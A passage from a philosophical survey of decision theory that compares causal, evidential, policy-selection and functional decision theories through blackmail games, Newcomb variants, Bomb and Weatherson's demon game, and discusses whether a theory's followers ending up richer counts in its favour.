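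The drawback is that she must treat the predictor's forecast as independent of what she does, however good its record. If she can rationally do that, she will make the same choice under EDT and CDT, and Rothfus accepts that conclusion for fully rational agents. Someone who thinks that a long record of correct forecasts is evidence about the next one will find Autonomy hard to accept.

Autonomy also helps more in XOR blackmail than in mechanical blackmail. In XOR blackmail, an evidential agent who respects Autonomy does not treat paying as evidence about termites, so she plans to refuse and then refuses. In mechanical blackmail, an agent following either theory can respect Autonomy throughout and still rank refusing best at first, then pay. Before the forecast, settling on refusal causes the blackmailer to leave her alone and is also evidence that this will happen. After the demand, paying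 causes the program to stop and is also evidence that it will.

This need not conflict with Rothfus's theorem. In the framework he shares with Huttegger, a plan consists of the acts it prescribes, and an act tomorrow cannot cause a forecast today. But the agent's decision to adopt the plan, which the framework leaves out, does influence the blackmailer.

Another response is to change how the agent evaluates plans. On Huttegger and Rothfus's reading of a conditional plan, the agent supposes that the letter has in fact come. This makes an evidential agent consistent, because she plans to pay from the start. A causal agent can use the same reading in mechanical blackmail. Supposing that the demand has in fact come, she does better by paying than by refusing, so she also plans to pay and then does. Both agents are now consistent, but neither ends up with more money. They have dropped the first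 principle, because they no longer rank a response by its effect on who receives a letter or a demand.

The resolute agent keeps the first principle and drops the second. McClennen described resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty (2013)*, the basic problem is whether people are psychologically capable of it. A resolute agent's choice at a given point can depend on parts of the decision tree she has already left behind, and by then she may see nothing to gain from honouring the arrangement.

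Refusing to pay in response to the termite letter saves her $1,000 whether or not she has termites, while refusing a blackmailer who has targeted her by mistake costs her $999,000. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend that she keep her plan to refuse in the termite case because refusing leaves her better off, but can't give that reason in the other case.

Some causal decision theorists prefer to change the model of the decision. Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that an agent should represent how her beliefs, desires and intentions bring about her acts. With this "reflexive" model, he argues, a causal decision theorist can rationally take one box in Newcomb's problem and drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. The toxin puzzle resembles blackmail more closely than Newcomb's problem does, because in both the toxin puzzle and blackmail the agent acts after the benefit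 of her intention has arrived.

### A causal theory that evaluates plans

As the Adversarial Offer showed, a CDT agent usually treats its own future act as evidence about an earlier forecast, but not when it is choosing that act. Spencer (2022), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, proposes a constraint on rational preferences, the Guaranteed Principle, and uses a sequential problem to argue that CDT violates it.

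Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, traces the violation in Spencer's problem to this difference in the treatment of present and future acts. His version of CDT values both in the same way. It respects the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's problem, but Rothfus shows that it does not in every problem, so equal treatment is not enough to meet Spencer's objection in general.

In the Adversarial Offer, equal treatment would lead the buyer on Monday to value Tuesday's purchase as he will on Tuesday, at 50 cents or more, so he would not pay 20 cents to cancel it. His attitudes on the two days would agree, and he would no longer be certain to lose. But on Tuesday he would still buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, 5 cents more than if he had paid to cancel.

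Even with equal treatment, CDT would still reverse its advice in mechanical blackmail. To keep to her plan, the agent would have to give weight to an influence on the forecast that she no longer has, which has no obvious justification in a causal theory.

### The case for requiring consistency

Perhaps consistency is part of what it is to have a plan. Huttegger and Rothfus observe that if someone ranks plan A above plan B one day and reverses the ranking the next, it is unclear whether she was ever judging them as plans. A plan is supposed to cover everything she can foresee, so her first ranking should already have taken all of that into account.

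Huttegger and Rothfus require only that the rest of an acceptable plan stay acceptable, so a plan that a person first rejected may become acceptable later. Suppose she cannot compare two jobs, and may either accept the first now or wait and choose between the second and the first at a slightly lower salary. Waiting in order to take the first job at the lower salary looks like a bad plan. But if she does wait, she may still be unable to compare that job with the second, and so unable to rule it out. Huttegger and Rothfus think a rational person could be in this position, so they don't count it as a fault.

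The blackmail reversals violate even the weaker condition when the agent ranks policies by their overall results. The reversals can also cost her money, since the causal agent in mechanical blackmail and the evidential agent in XOR blackmail would each pay to be bound to refuse, while an agent who would refuse anyway has no need to.

Such a fee is not a Dutch book like the one in the Adversarial Offer, because it buys each agent protection from what she would otherwise do. She loses only in comparison with someone whose preferences would not reverse, but that comparison counts against both theories equally.

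Hammond used dynamic consistency to defend expected utility theory. His "consequentialism" is the view that only the consequences of acts should matter to a choice. If so, it should not matter whether an agent fixes her whole plan at the start or makes the same decisions one at a time. But it does matter for both blackmailed agents, who would refuse if they could fix their plans at the start but pay when they choose later.

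Yet the idea that only consequences matter also supports paying the blackmailer. It implies that an agent who has received the demand should ignore why she received it and choose the smaller loss. In ordinary problems, this argument agrees with the argument for keeping to her plan, because what happens to her does not depend on how she would respond. The two arguments conflict when there is a predictor, so an appeal to consequences alone cannot settle whether she should keep to her plan.

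### The case against requiring it

Schwarz denies that choices at different times must fit together in this way. In his view, an agent should make the most of her situation, which includes only what she can now control. She should treat her future acts like the acts of another person, and neither player in a prisoner's dilemma is at fault for failing to control the other. Judging her by the whole plan she might have chosen would credit her with control she does not have.

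This defence works for both theories. A causal agent who cannot bind herself cannot ensure, before the blackmailer makes a forecast, that she will refuse to pay, and an evidential agent cannot ensure it before the termite letter arrives. Each may regret that she will pay, without making a mistake either then or when she pays.

Schwarz rejects Gallow's comparison with a shared pasture because the agent's earlier and later selves want the same money. The earlier self's lack of control over the later one explains why she cannot impose her plan, but not why a later self with the same aim should want to depart from it.

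Brian Hedden offers a more radical defence, arguing that the standards of rationality apply to a person at a single time. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses this "time-slice" view to argue that a person is not in principle one unified decision-maker over time. So even if a person's choices together leave her poorer, it doesn't follow that any of them was irrational. The evidential agent facing the letter and the causal agent facing the demand each need only respond correctly to what they believe and want at the time. This answers the charge of inconsistency against both, but leaves open whether EDT or CDT describes the correct response.

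Schwarz himself rejects the related view that people should match their beliefs to their present sensory input alone. *Dynamic rationality* points out that they would then have to suspend most beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, adds that an agent who ignored her past beliefs could manipulate her evidence to become more confident of pleasant things she cannot control. But these arguments do not show that an agent's choices must follow an earlier plan. Both blackmailed agents may update their beliefs perfectly and still reverse their preferences.

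Defenders of either theory can also blame the predictor, as Schwarz does in Gallow's three-box case. In both blackmail games, being disposed to pay costs more than being disposed to refuse, but that does not settle whether someone already disposed to pay should pay.

CDT's reversal can be defended by a principle that does not excuse EDT's. The principle, which Schwarz takes from Ahmed, is that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would make one better off. It also supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The causal agent who pays to stop the program satisfies the principle, because refusing would have left her far worse off. The evidential agent who pays the termite predictor violates it, because refusing would have left her better off whatever the state of her house.

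An evidentialist will not accept that verdict, because the same principle implies that she is wrong to take one box. She can judge an act by how well off she expects to be given that she does it, and by that standard she is right to pay when she gets the termite letter. But she is then also right to pay to stop the program. EDT and CDT agree that the later choice in mechanical blackmail is the best one available, while only someone who already accepts EDT can say this about paying in XOR blackmail.

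## Would choosing a whole policy in advance solve the problem?

An agent could try to avoid these reversals by choosing a whole policy before she observes anything, and then acting on it whatever she observes. This method, called policy selection, is a short algorithm:

1. List every policy.
2. Calculate each policy's expected utility from her prior, the probabilities she starts with.
3. Pick the policy with the highest expected utility.
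4. After observing something, do what that policy prescribes, without recalculating.

An agent with two acts available after each of ten possible observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies to choose from. In mechanical blackmail there are only two, because the agent chooses only if a demand arrives.

Someone who chooses a whole policy in advance can still act on what she learns, because a policy can make her act depend on any evidence she gets. But she gives up using that evidence to rate the policies again. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that she first expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. He objects that her prior would have her eat the avocado. Abram Demski correctly replied that the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like" does better by her prior than "eat avocado".

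Soares and Fallenstein argue that she can only gain by choosing a whole policy in advance. One of the policies available to her prescribes exactly what she would have done by updating, so the best policy is at least as good as that one. But this holds only on average, according to her prior. After a particular observation, the best policy may be much worse for her than updating.

The second step can use either theory. If *s* is a state of the world and o[π, s] is the outcome of following policy π in it, the two versions are:

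$$V_{\mathrm{causal}}(\pi)=\sum_s P(s\mid \mathrm{do}(\pi))\,u(o[\pi,s])$$

$$V_{\mathrm{evidential}}(\pi)=\sum_s P(s\mid \pi)\,u(o[\pi,s])$$

### The three blackmail games

If the agent chooses her policy before the letter arrives in XOR blackmail, or before the blackmailer makes a forecast in mechanical blackmail, CDT and EDT both rank refusing best, so she refuses whichever theory she uses.

The two versions disagree about Retro Blackmail, where the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from its original code. In the causal version, the agent assigns a fixed probability *q* to the researcher having predicted that it would pay. Refusing then has an expected cost of $150 million × *q* and paying has an expected cost of $100 million × *q*, so the agent pays. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal policy selection fixes their first virus example but not this one. In the evidential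 version, the agent refuses, because a policy of refusing is evidence that the original code leads to refusal and so has an expected cost of zero, while paying costs $100 million.

| | CDT, one act at a time | EDT, one act at a time | Causal policy selection | Evidential policy selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
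| Retro Blackmail | Decline the patch, then pay | Install the patch | Pay | Refuse |

Demski had long thought that XOR blackmail was the main argument for CDT over EDT that worked. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he withdraws it because evidential policy selection also recommends refusing. A causal decision theorist who wants to refuse in mechanical blackmail needs policy selection anyway, and once both theories use it, they give the same advice in XOR blackmail. The case still counts against EDT as most evidentialists defend it, since they judge each act by the agent's present evidence. CDT recommends refusing even without policy selection.

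Demski then looks for a case that policy selection does not fix. A factory has built equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind values smoking at 10 and the other at −1, and both value destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes. The robots use their own desires in their calculations but have no beliefs about what those desires are.

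If only the robots that like smoking ever smoked, smoking would be a sure sign that the hunter was coming. Smoking would be worth 10 − 100 = −90 and abstaining would be worth 0, so EDT recommends abstaining. If both kinds sometimes smoke by accident, the robots that like smoking end up smoking only 1.5 times as often as the accident rate. Then 60 per cent of smokers are on the hunter's list, and smoking and abstaining are both worth −50. CDT recommends smoking to the robots that like it, because smoking doesn't attract the hunter. Demski thinks policy selection cannot help, because the robots can't go back to a standpoint from which they knew less.

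One of Demski's readers objected that the calculation is inconsistent, because the robot accepts that it may be the kind that dislikes smoking but still values smoking at 10 in that case. Demski also admits that the robots are badly designed. The example therefore supports causal evaluation only for agents with an odd kind of ignorance about themselves, and XOR blackmail doesn't require that assumption.

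### Cohesive, updateless and functional decision theory

Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory fixes the starting point at the beginning of the agent's life and can use either causal or evidential evaluation. It includes no claims about programs or copies.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) is closer to evidential policy selection. Its first version chose one act at a time, rating each from the prior, and *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that this could leave an agent unable to coordinate with herself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to her and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have taken had it landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. If she sees heads and thinks it 80 per cent likely that she would take $10 on tails, then taking $10 is worth $8 and taking $20 is worth $4. She takes $10, and by the same reasoning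 she would take $10 on tails. The second version compares whole policies, so she takes $20 whichever way the coin lands and receives $20.

Functional decision theory (FDT) changes what the agent imagines varying. Yudkowsky and Soares write its rule as follows, where F(x) is the output of her decision procedure after she observes *x*:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(x)=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\;E\big(u\mid \mathrm{do}(F(x)=a)\big)$$

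A follower of CDT who sees a letter updates on it and then imagines changing her act. A follower of FDT imagines changing what her procedure outputs *given the letter*, along with every forecast that depends on that output, including the one that determined whether the letter came. This version of FDT chooses a single output. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, though the two give different answers only in some problems with several agents. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT and CDT can share one equation for expected utility. CDT holds fixed everything that the physical act does not influence, while FDT holds fixed only what the decision procedure does not influence.

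### The same refusal for different reasons

In XOR blackmail, FDT and CDT both recommend refusing to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if a refuser with termites had paid instead. On CDT, the letter would still have come, whereas on FDT, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter.

Under FDT, her choice determines whether the letter goes to a house with termites or one without, but it doesn't affect whether her house has them. Under CDT, refusing is worth $1,000 more than paying. Under FDT, the difference is $990 if the prior chance of termites is 1 per cent, because a payer who has termites gets no letter and keeps her money.

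FDT and CDT would give different advice if the predictor also promised to clear any termites when the agent pays. FDT would still recommend refusing, because the predictor never writes to a payer who has termites, so no payer benefits from the promise. CDT's advice would be unstable. An agent who expects to refuse infers that she has termites, and removing them is well worth $1,000. Once she expects to pay, she infers that she has none, and keeping the money looks better.

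### Refusing after the policy has failed

The most obvious drawback of policy selection appears in mechanical blackmail when the blackmailer mistakenly targets someone who would refuse to pay. Suppose she targets every payer and one refuser in 10,000. A million payers would then lose $1 billion in total and a million refusers $100 million, but the refusers' loss would fall entirely on 100 people, each of whom could have stopped the program by paying $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a person should refuse even knowing that the forecast was wrong.

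In MacAskill's Bomb, an agent who follows the policy that looked best in advance dies. She must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. CDT and EDT recommend Right, and FDT recommends Left.

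A policy of taking Right costs $100. If death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, a policy of taking Left costs *D*/10²⁴ dollars on average, so Left is the better policy unless *D* is above 10²⁶. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts the recommendation to take Left because someone who would take Left will almost never find a bomb there.

The calculation assumes that the predictor forecast what the agent would do *on seeing the bomb*. If she instead simulated the agent seeing an empty Left box, the agent can adopt a policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. That policy avoids both paying the fee and being burned, so policy selection recommends Right to an agent who sees a bomb.

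It also assumes that the agent was certain of the set-up from the start. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and thought at the start that a prankster might put a bomb in Left regardless of what she would do. If she gave this a probability above 1 in 100,000 and couldn't tell the prankster's bomb from the predictor's, taking Right would be the better policy. An ordinary person who feels sure that she should take Right may be responding partly to such doubts, which MacAskill's description rules out.

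Even with those doubts removed, MacAskill thinks taking Left is plainly wrong. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each act would bring should choose the act with the best result. If someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain, he replies that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

Demski answers that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and should judge them by how well they do across all the possible outcomes. By that test, the person who burns is like a gambler who loses a very good bet. But unlike a gambler, who cannot take back her bet after seeing the result, the agent can still take Right. Her average result across the possible outcomes explains why she should want to be someone who would take Left. To conclude that she should now take Left, Demski must also claim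 that a rational act is whatever the best policy prescribes, which MacAskill denies.

### Where does the agent start?

Policy selection's recommendation can depend on when the agent chooses her policy. In mechanical blackmail, if she chooses after the forecast but before the demand, causal policy selection recommends paying and evidential policy selection recommends refusing, just as CDT and EDT gave different recommendations about the lawyer's device.

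Evidential policy selection also depends on timing. It avoids the mistake attributed to EDT only if the agent can rate policies using beliefs from a time when she didn't know that a truthful termite letter would come. If her earliest beliefs already include the letter's arrival, rating policies by those beliefs gives the same comparison that EDT makes after the letter arrives, so she pays.

Meacham evaluates policies from the beginning of the agent's life, which is a definite point but not always early enough. If a predictor acts before the agent is born, as in his example, causal evaluation from birth still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

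Going back further has a price as well. In Counterfactual Mugging, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, provided it foresees that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5\times 10{,}000-0.5\times 100=4{,}950.$$

Policy selection therefore recommends handing over $100 after tails, even though the agent then gains nothing by paying. Suppose Omega instead uses a distant digit of π, paying out if the digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. The digit was never a matter of chance, so to value the policy in the same way, the agent has to evaluate it from a state in which she did not know the digit. An agent who has always known the digit cannot do this, because she was never in such a state.

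### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

FDT also requires the agent to know which parts of the world depend on her decision procedure. MacAskill thinks there is often no fact about this. He describes two calculators that are identical except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the minus sign means "negative" where the second calculator was made, the two compute different things, but if it means "positive" there, they compute the same thing. He thinks the answer depends only on how we choose to read the two physical objects. A predictor's simulation likewise counts as running the agent's algorithm on some readings and not on others.

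Most predictors would not be running the agent's algorithm in any natural sense. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT would seem to treat this connection as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill finds this awkward, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the forecast. He also imagines changing a simple physical cause, step by step, until it becomes a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

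Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the agent has to suppose something impossible, since her procedure's output is a mathematical fact. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, as in a proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT worked like that, supposing that it recommended paying would imply both that the blackmailer sends a demand and that she doesn't. Schwarz adds that nothing determines which other outputs should stay the same. If supposing a different answer to one problem also changes FDT's answers to others, it might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. He asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses, which is possible.

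In his case Procreation, FDT treats even a man's own existence as depending on his choice. The man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. Cohesive Decision Theory avoids this problem because the man already exists at the beginning of his life, and nothing he plans from then on makes his existence less likely.

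Schwarz would instead get the agent to refuse by changing what she wants. If a target of mechanical blackmail would rather lose $999,000 than give in, CDT recommends refusing both before the forecast and after the demand. A blackmailer who foresees this leaves her alone. The approach works even in Retro Blackmail, if the agent's original code includes this aversion to giving in. But CDT's advice to someone who cares only about money stays the same. MacAskill's alternative is to apply CDT to dispositions as well as acts, which leads to the same verdict as Parfit's and does not resolve the conflict between plan and act.

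### Attempts to make functional decision theory precise

In July 2026, a defender of FDT answered the question about algorithms with a pragmatic version of the theory. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision-making, using ordinary methods such as comparing code or testing both on many inputs. For each likely match, she finds the best policy for responding to what she might observe, assuming the other process follows the same policy, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. She follows the best of these policies if it beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT.

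This deals well with the calculators. Adding or removing a minus sign turns each one's answers into the other's, so a person who knows one can predict the other, whatever the sign means. It also makes the sudden switch less strange. If the agent gives probability *c* to a perfect match with Newcomb's predictor, and otherwise treats the contents of the box as fixed, taking one box is better by

$$1{,}000{,}000\,c-1{,}000$$

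dollars. As the match becomes less likely, this advantage shrinks gradually and disappears at *c* = 0.1 per cent. Under any theory of expected utility, the recommended act changes suddenly when the values of two options cross.

The pragmatic version recommends taking both boxes when the predictor looks only at nationality. Anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable will find that unsatisfying. A successful test also doesn't show that the agent should treat the other process as under her control. A causal decision theorist can agree that the predictor's simulation matches her perfectly and still hold its output fixed, because the simulation has already run.

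The steps also leave out when the agent should do the calculation. In mechanical blackmail, if she evaluates refusing from before the demand, it is worth $0, which is better than paying. If she takes the demand as given, the match gains her nothing and she pays. The proposal's defender treats Bomb as a game like ransomware, in which following a good policy means burning in rare cases. That describes the policy accurately, but it gives up Guaranteed Payoffs, as the original theory did.

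Another proposal addresses Schwarz's problem by drawing causal arrows between mathematical facts. An agent with limited computing power may not yet know what her procedure will output, so she can assign probabilities to several answers without contradicting herself. How those probabilities depend on one another would then show which facts are downstream of her decision, much as it does for physical causes. When she considers changing her output, she must also forget any observation downstream of it. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, this means forgetting that she has already reached the city, so FDT recommends paying the driver.

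This explains how an agent could reason about an output that turns out to be impossible. It does not yet give her a general way to forget a fact she has already worked out, and one step still relies on intuition about which facts depend on which. When those dependencies are clear, though, the proposal can handle a case that evidential policy selection cannot. Suppose that early in life, before she has thought about policies at all, an agent proves that either she will die soon or she will burn $10, but not both. If that proof is already part of her prior, evidential policy selection recommends burning the money. The proposal recommends keeping it if her death does not depend on her decision.

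## Does it matter which theory ends up richer?

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, followers of EDT average $990,000 and followers of CDT average $11,000. Ahmed and Price turn this gap into an argument against CDT:

1. In Newcomb problems, taking one box has a higher average return than taking both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Taking one box therefore foreseeably does better.
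4. CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

They conclude that taking one box is rational. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a taunt that David Lewis said he and others who take both boxes sometimes heard.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that people who take both boxes never had a choice about whether to have a million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the million for people she expected to choose irrationally. He called such people "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that their choice caused the reward.

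Lewis hoped both sides could agree that a good enough predictor can enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. To his regret, he found that evidentialists need not accept this, and he called the result a standoff. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to go against EDT. If EDT recommended taking both boxes, she would fill the opaque box for people who take one. Taking one box would then be strong evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend that instead. If EDT recommended taking one box, she would fill the opaque box for people who take both, so EDT would recommend taking both. If EDT ranked the two acts equally, neither would go against it and she would never leave the million, so EDT would favor taking both for the extra $1,000. Every case leads to a contradiction, so nobody could run this game.

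Ahmed attacks Lewis's answer by linking it to a dispute about free will. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of her own accord, but a predictor would have made her do it if she had been about to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that such cases can be read as Newcomb problems, so anyone who says that people who take both boxes lacked the opportunity to get rich must also say that certain opportunities exist in Frankfurt cases, which not everyone will accept.

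Evidentialists need an answer like Lewis's when both boxes are transparent. A follower of FDT usually finds both boxes full and leaves with a million, while a follower of EDT finds one of them empty and leaves with $1,000. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the evidentialist says this comparison is unfair because the two people saw different things and so faced different choices. Both sides therefore think earnings matter only among people who face the same choice, but they disagree about when two choices are the same.

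### Giving everyone the same chances

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), supports Lewis with a game called Bluecomb. An observer puts the million in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who takes one box every month throws away $1,000 each time but still becomes far richer than a green-eyed person who takes both. Wells thinks Newcomb's predictor may likewise be rewarding some feature of the brain that people who take one box tend to have. On his view, earnings are a sign of rationality only if everyone has the same opportunities.

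He then describes a game that meets this standard and in which EDT does worse. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying has no effect on what is inside. A predictor has foreseen which she will do and has set a light accordingly:

| | Predictor foresaw paying for the box | Predictor foresaw taking it for free |
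|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on half the time | Light on |
| Invoice in the box | Light off | Light on half the time |

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

Suppose the predictor is infallible and the agent sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor foresaw this, and the light could be on only if the box holds the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is two-thirds, which is worth about $2,667, so EDT recommends paying. If the light is off, she is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free and expects to lose about $3,667 by paying, so EDT again recommends paying. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, EDT still recommends paying, by a margin of about $220.

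Before she looks, however, the chance of a cheque is 50 per cent whatever she does later. The expected value is −$2,000 if she pays for the box and $1,000 if she takes it for free. An evidential agent knows that she will pay for the box if she sees the light, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing it and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light and takes the box for free whatever it shows, because paying $3,000 would not change what is inside. She gains $1,000 on average.

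Like the letter in XOR blackmail, the light makes the agent's act evidence about something that was independent of the act before. The $2,000 fee is like the money an evidential agent would spend to have her mail stopped.

An evidentialist might blame the loss on the evidential agent's inability to commit herself. If she could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so, and she would do as well as the causal agent. Wells replies that the causal agent can't commit herself either, so this inability can't explain why the evidential agent does worse.

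### Did the two agents face the same problem?

Ahmed (2020) replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer with the same opportunities. When the agents decide whether to look at the light, the evidential agent expects to pay for the box if she looks, and the causal agent expects not to. Because they have different evidence about what will happen later, they aren't facing the same choice. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him on this point.

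Ahmed adds that Wells's example can lead to four decision problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. Comparing people who have seen the light shows how EDT's followers can do better at each choice but worse overall.

| | Light on | Light off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | +$3,000 (25% of the time) | −$3,667 (75%) | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | +$2,667 (75% of the time) | −$4,000 (25%) | +$1,000 |

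People who pay for the box do better than the others whether the light is on or off. They do worse overall because they see the light off three times as often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing only people with the same evidence favours paying for the box, while comparing everyone who looked favours taking it for free.

Weatherson thinks Ahmed's reply would also undermine the original argument against CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent believes the opaque box is empty and the evidential agent believes it is full, because each knows what she is likely to do. If such a difference in belief makes a comparison unfair, then it is also unfair to compare the two agents' earnings in Newcomb's problem.

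An evidentialist could answer that two people may begin Newcomb's problem with the same beliefs, if neither knows yet which theory she will follow. But the same is possible in Wells's game. Suppose both agents think that, after seeing the light, they are equally likely to pay for the box or take it for free. Each then expects −$500 from looking and −$1,000 from paying the $2,000 fee, so both look. The evidential agent then loses $2,000 on average, and the causal agent gains $1,000. Ahmed could still compare the agents by colour of light, but he could no longer say that they had different evidence at the start. He also describes another case in which followers of CDT end up worse off with the same opportunities.

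### A predictor who forecasts a whole strategy

Weatherson's own example has no early choice that the agents could have different expectations about. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the agent but not to a demon. The agent says "Up" or "Down", and then the demon, who wants only to guess correctly, guesses how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

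| Coin | Agent says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, the demon predicted what she would say on heads and what she would say on tails. His predictions are almost never wrong. If he predicted that she would say the same thing either way, he learns nothing about the coin from her announcement and guesses at random, even if she doesn't say what he predicted.

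On heads, the agent should say Up, since she gets at least 40 for Up and nothing for Down. Every theory agrees on this, and the demon knows it. If the coin lands tails, her expected payoff depends on what he foresaw her saying on tails:

| | Demon foresaw Up on tails | Demon foresaw Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Say Up | 34 | 40 |
| Say Down | 22 | 44 |

In the left-hand column, the demon guesses at random. She gets the average of 40 and 28 if she says Up and the average of 0 and 44 if she says Down. In the right-hand column, he expects Up only on heads, so if she says Up, he wrongly guesses heads and she gets 40. If she says Down, he correctly guesses tails and she gets 44.

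EDT assumes that the demon foresaw her choice, so it compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and recommends Down. Her announcement then always reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, for an average of 42.

The versions of CDT disagree about choices like this one, and Weatherson uses Gallow's, which compares each act with its alternative. Gallow defends this comparison as a measure of the wealth that the choice creates. Someone who inherits a fortune and wastes part of it may still be rich, but her wealth does not show that she invested well.

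This standard can favour the act that leaves people poorer. Suppose envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time predicted that the agent would take Y, and is empty otherwise. People who take X average $10, which is $10 less than they would have got from Y. People who take Y get $20, which is $70 less than they would have averaged from X. Gallow's rule requires taking X because the shortfall is smaller.

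In Weatherson's game, the same rule recommends Up on tails. Someone who says Up expects to do 12 better than she would have done with Down (34 against 22), while someone who says Down expects to do only 4 better than with Up (44 against 40). A follower of Gallow's theory therefore says Up however the coin lands, and the demon has to guess at random. Her average payoff is

$$\frac{40+400+40+28}{4}=127.$$

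The causal agent ends up much richer than the evidential agent, although the goal of her theory is not the highest average. She averages 34 on tails instead of 44. But because she says Up on both heads and tails, the demon can't recognise heads, and she averages 220 on heads instead of 40.

Ahmed's complaint about Wells's game does not seem to apply to this one. After the coin lands tails, followers of both theories believe they would have said Up on heads and that the demon foresaw this. They may disagree about what he foresaw for tails, but only in the way they disagree about what is in Newcomb's box.

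### Changing a payoff that neither agent considers

Now replace the payoff of 400 with a variable *x*. It applies only when the coin lands heads, the agent says Up and the demon guesses tails. If *x* is above zero, both agents still say Up on heads. On tails, that payoff is no longer possible, so neither agent considers it and their choices stay the same. The evidential agent still averages 42, and Gallow's follower averages

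$$\frac{108+x}{4}.$$

The causal agent is poorer than the evidential agent whenever *x* is below 60. If *x* is 20, for instance, she averages 32. Which theory's followers end up richer therefore depends on *x*, which doesn't affect the only choice where the two theories differ.

Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently argue from earnings. EDT and Gallow's theory are both consequentialist in Hammond's sense, since they judge a choice by what may follow from it. Average earnings over the whole game also include what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed heads, which can't follow from anything the agent says on tails. Weatherson suspects that no consequentialist theory can use the argument but has not proved it. He leaves open whether a theory like FDT can.

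The value of *x* matters to someone who chooses a strategy before the demon makes his forecast. When *x* is 400, the best strategy is to say Up on both heads and tails. An evidential agent would give up as much as 85 beforehand to be bound to it, since otherwise she will say Down on tails. When *x* is 20, the best strategy is to say Up on heads and Down on tails. The evidential agent keeps to this strategy without being bound, while Gallow's follower would give up as much as 10 to be bound to it. In both versions, the poorer agent is the one who departs from the strategy she would have ranked best at the start. Someone who used policy selection would average 127 when *x* is 400 and 42 when *x* is 20.

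### Which problems are fair?

Defenders of FDT think earnings are a good test of a decision theory when the problem is fair, meaning the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. In one of their unfair problems, a predictor rewards only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. This predictor rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason.

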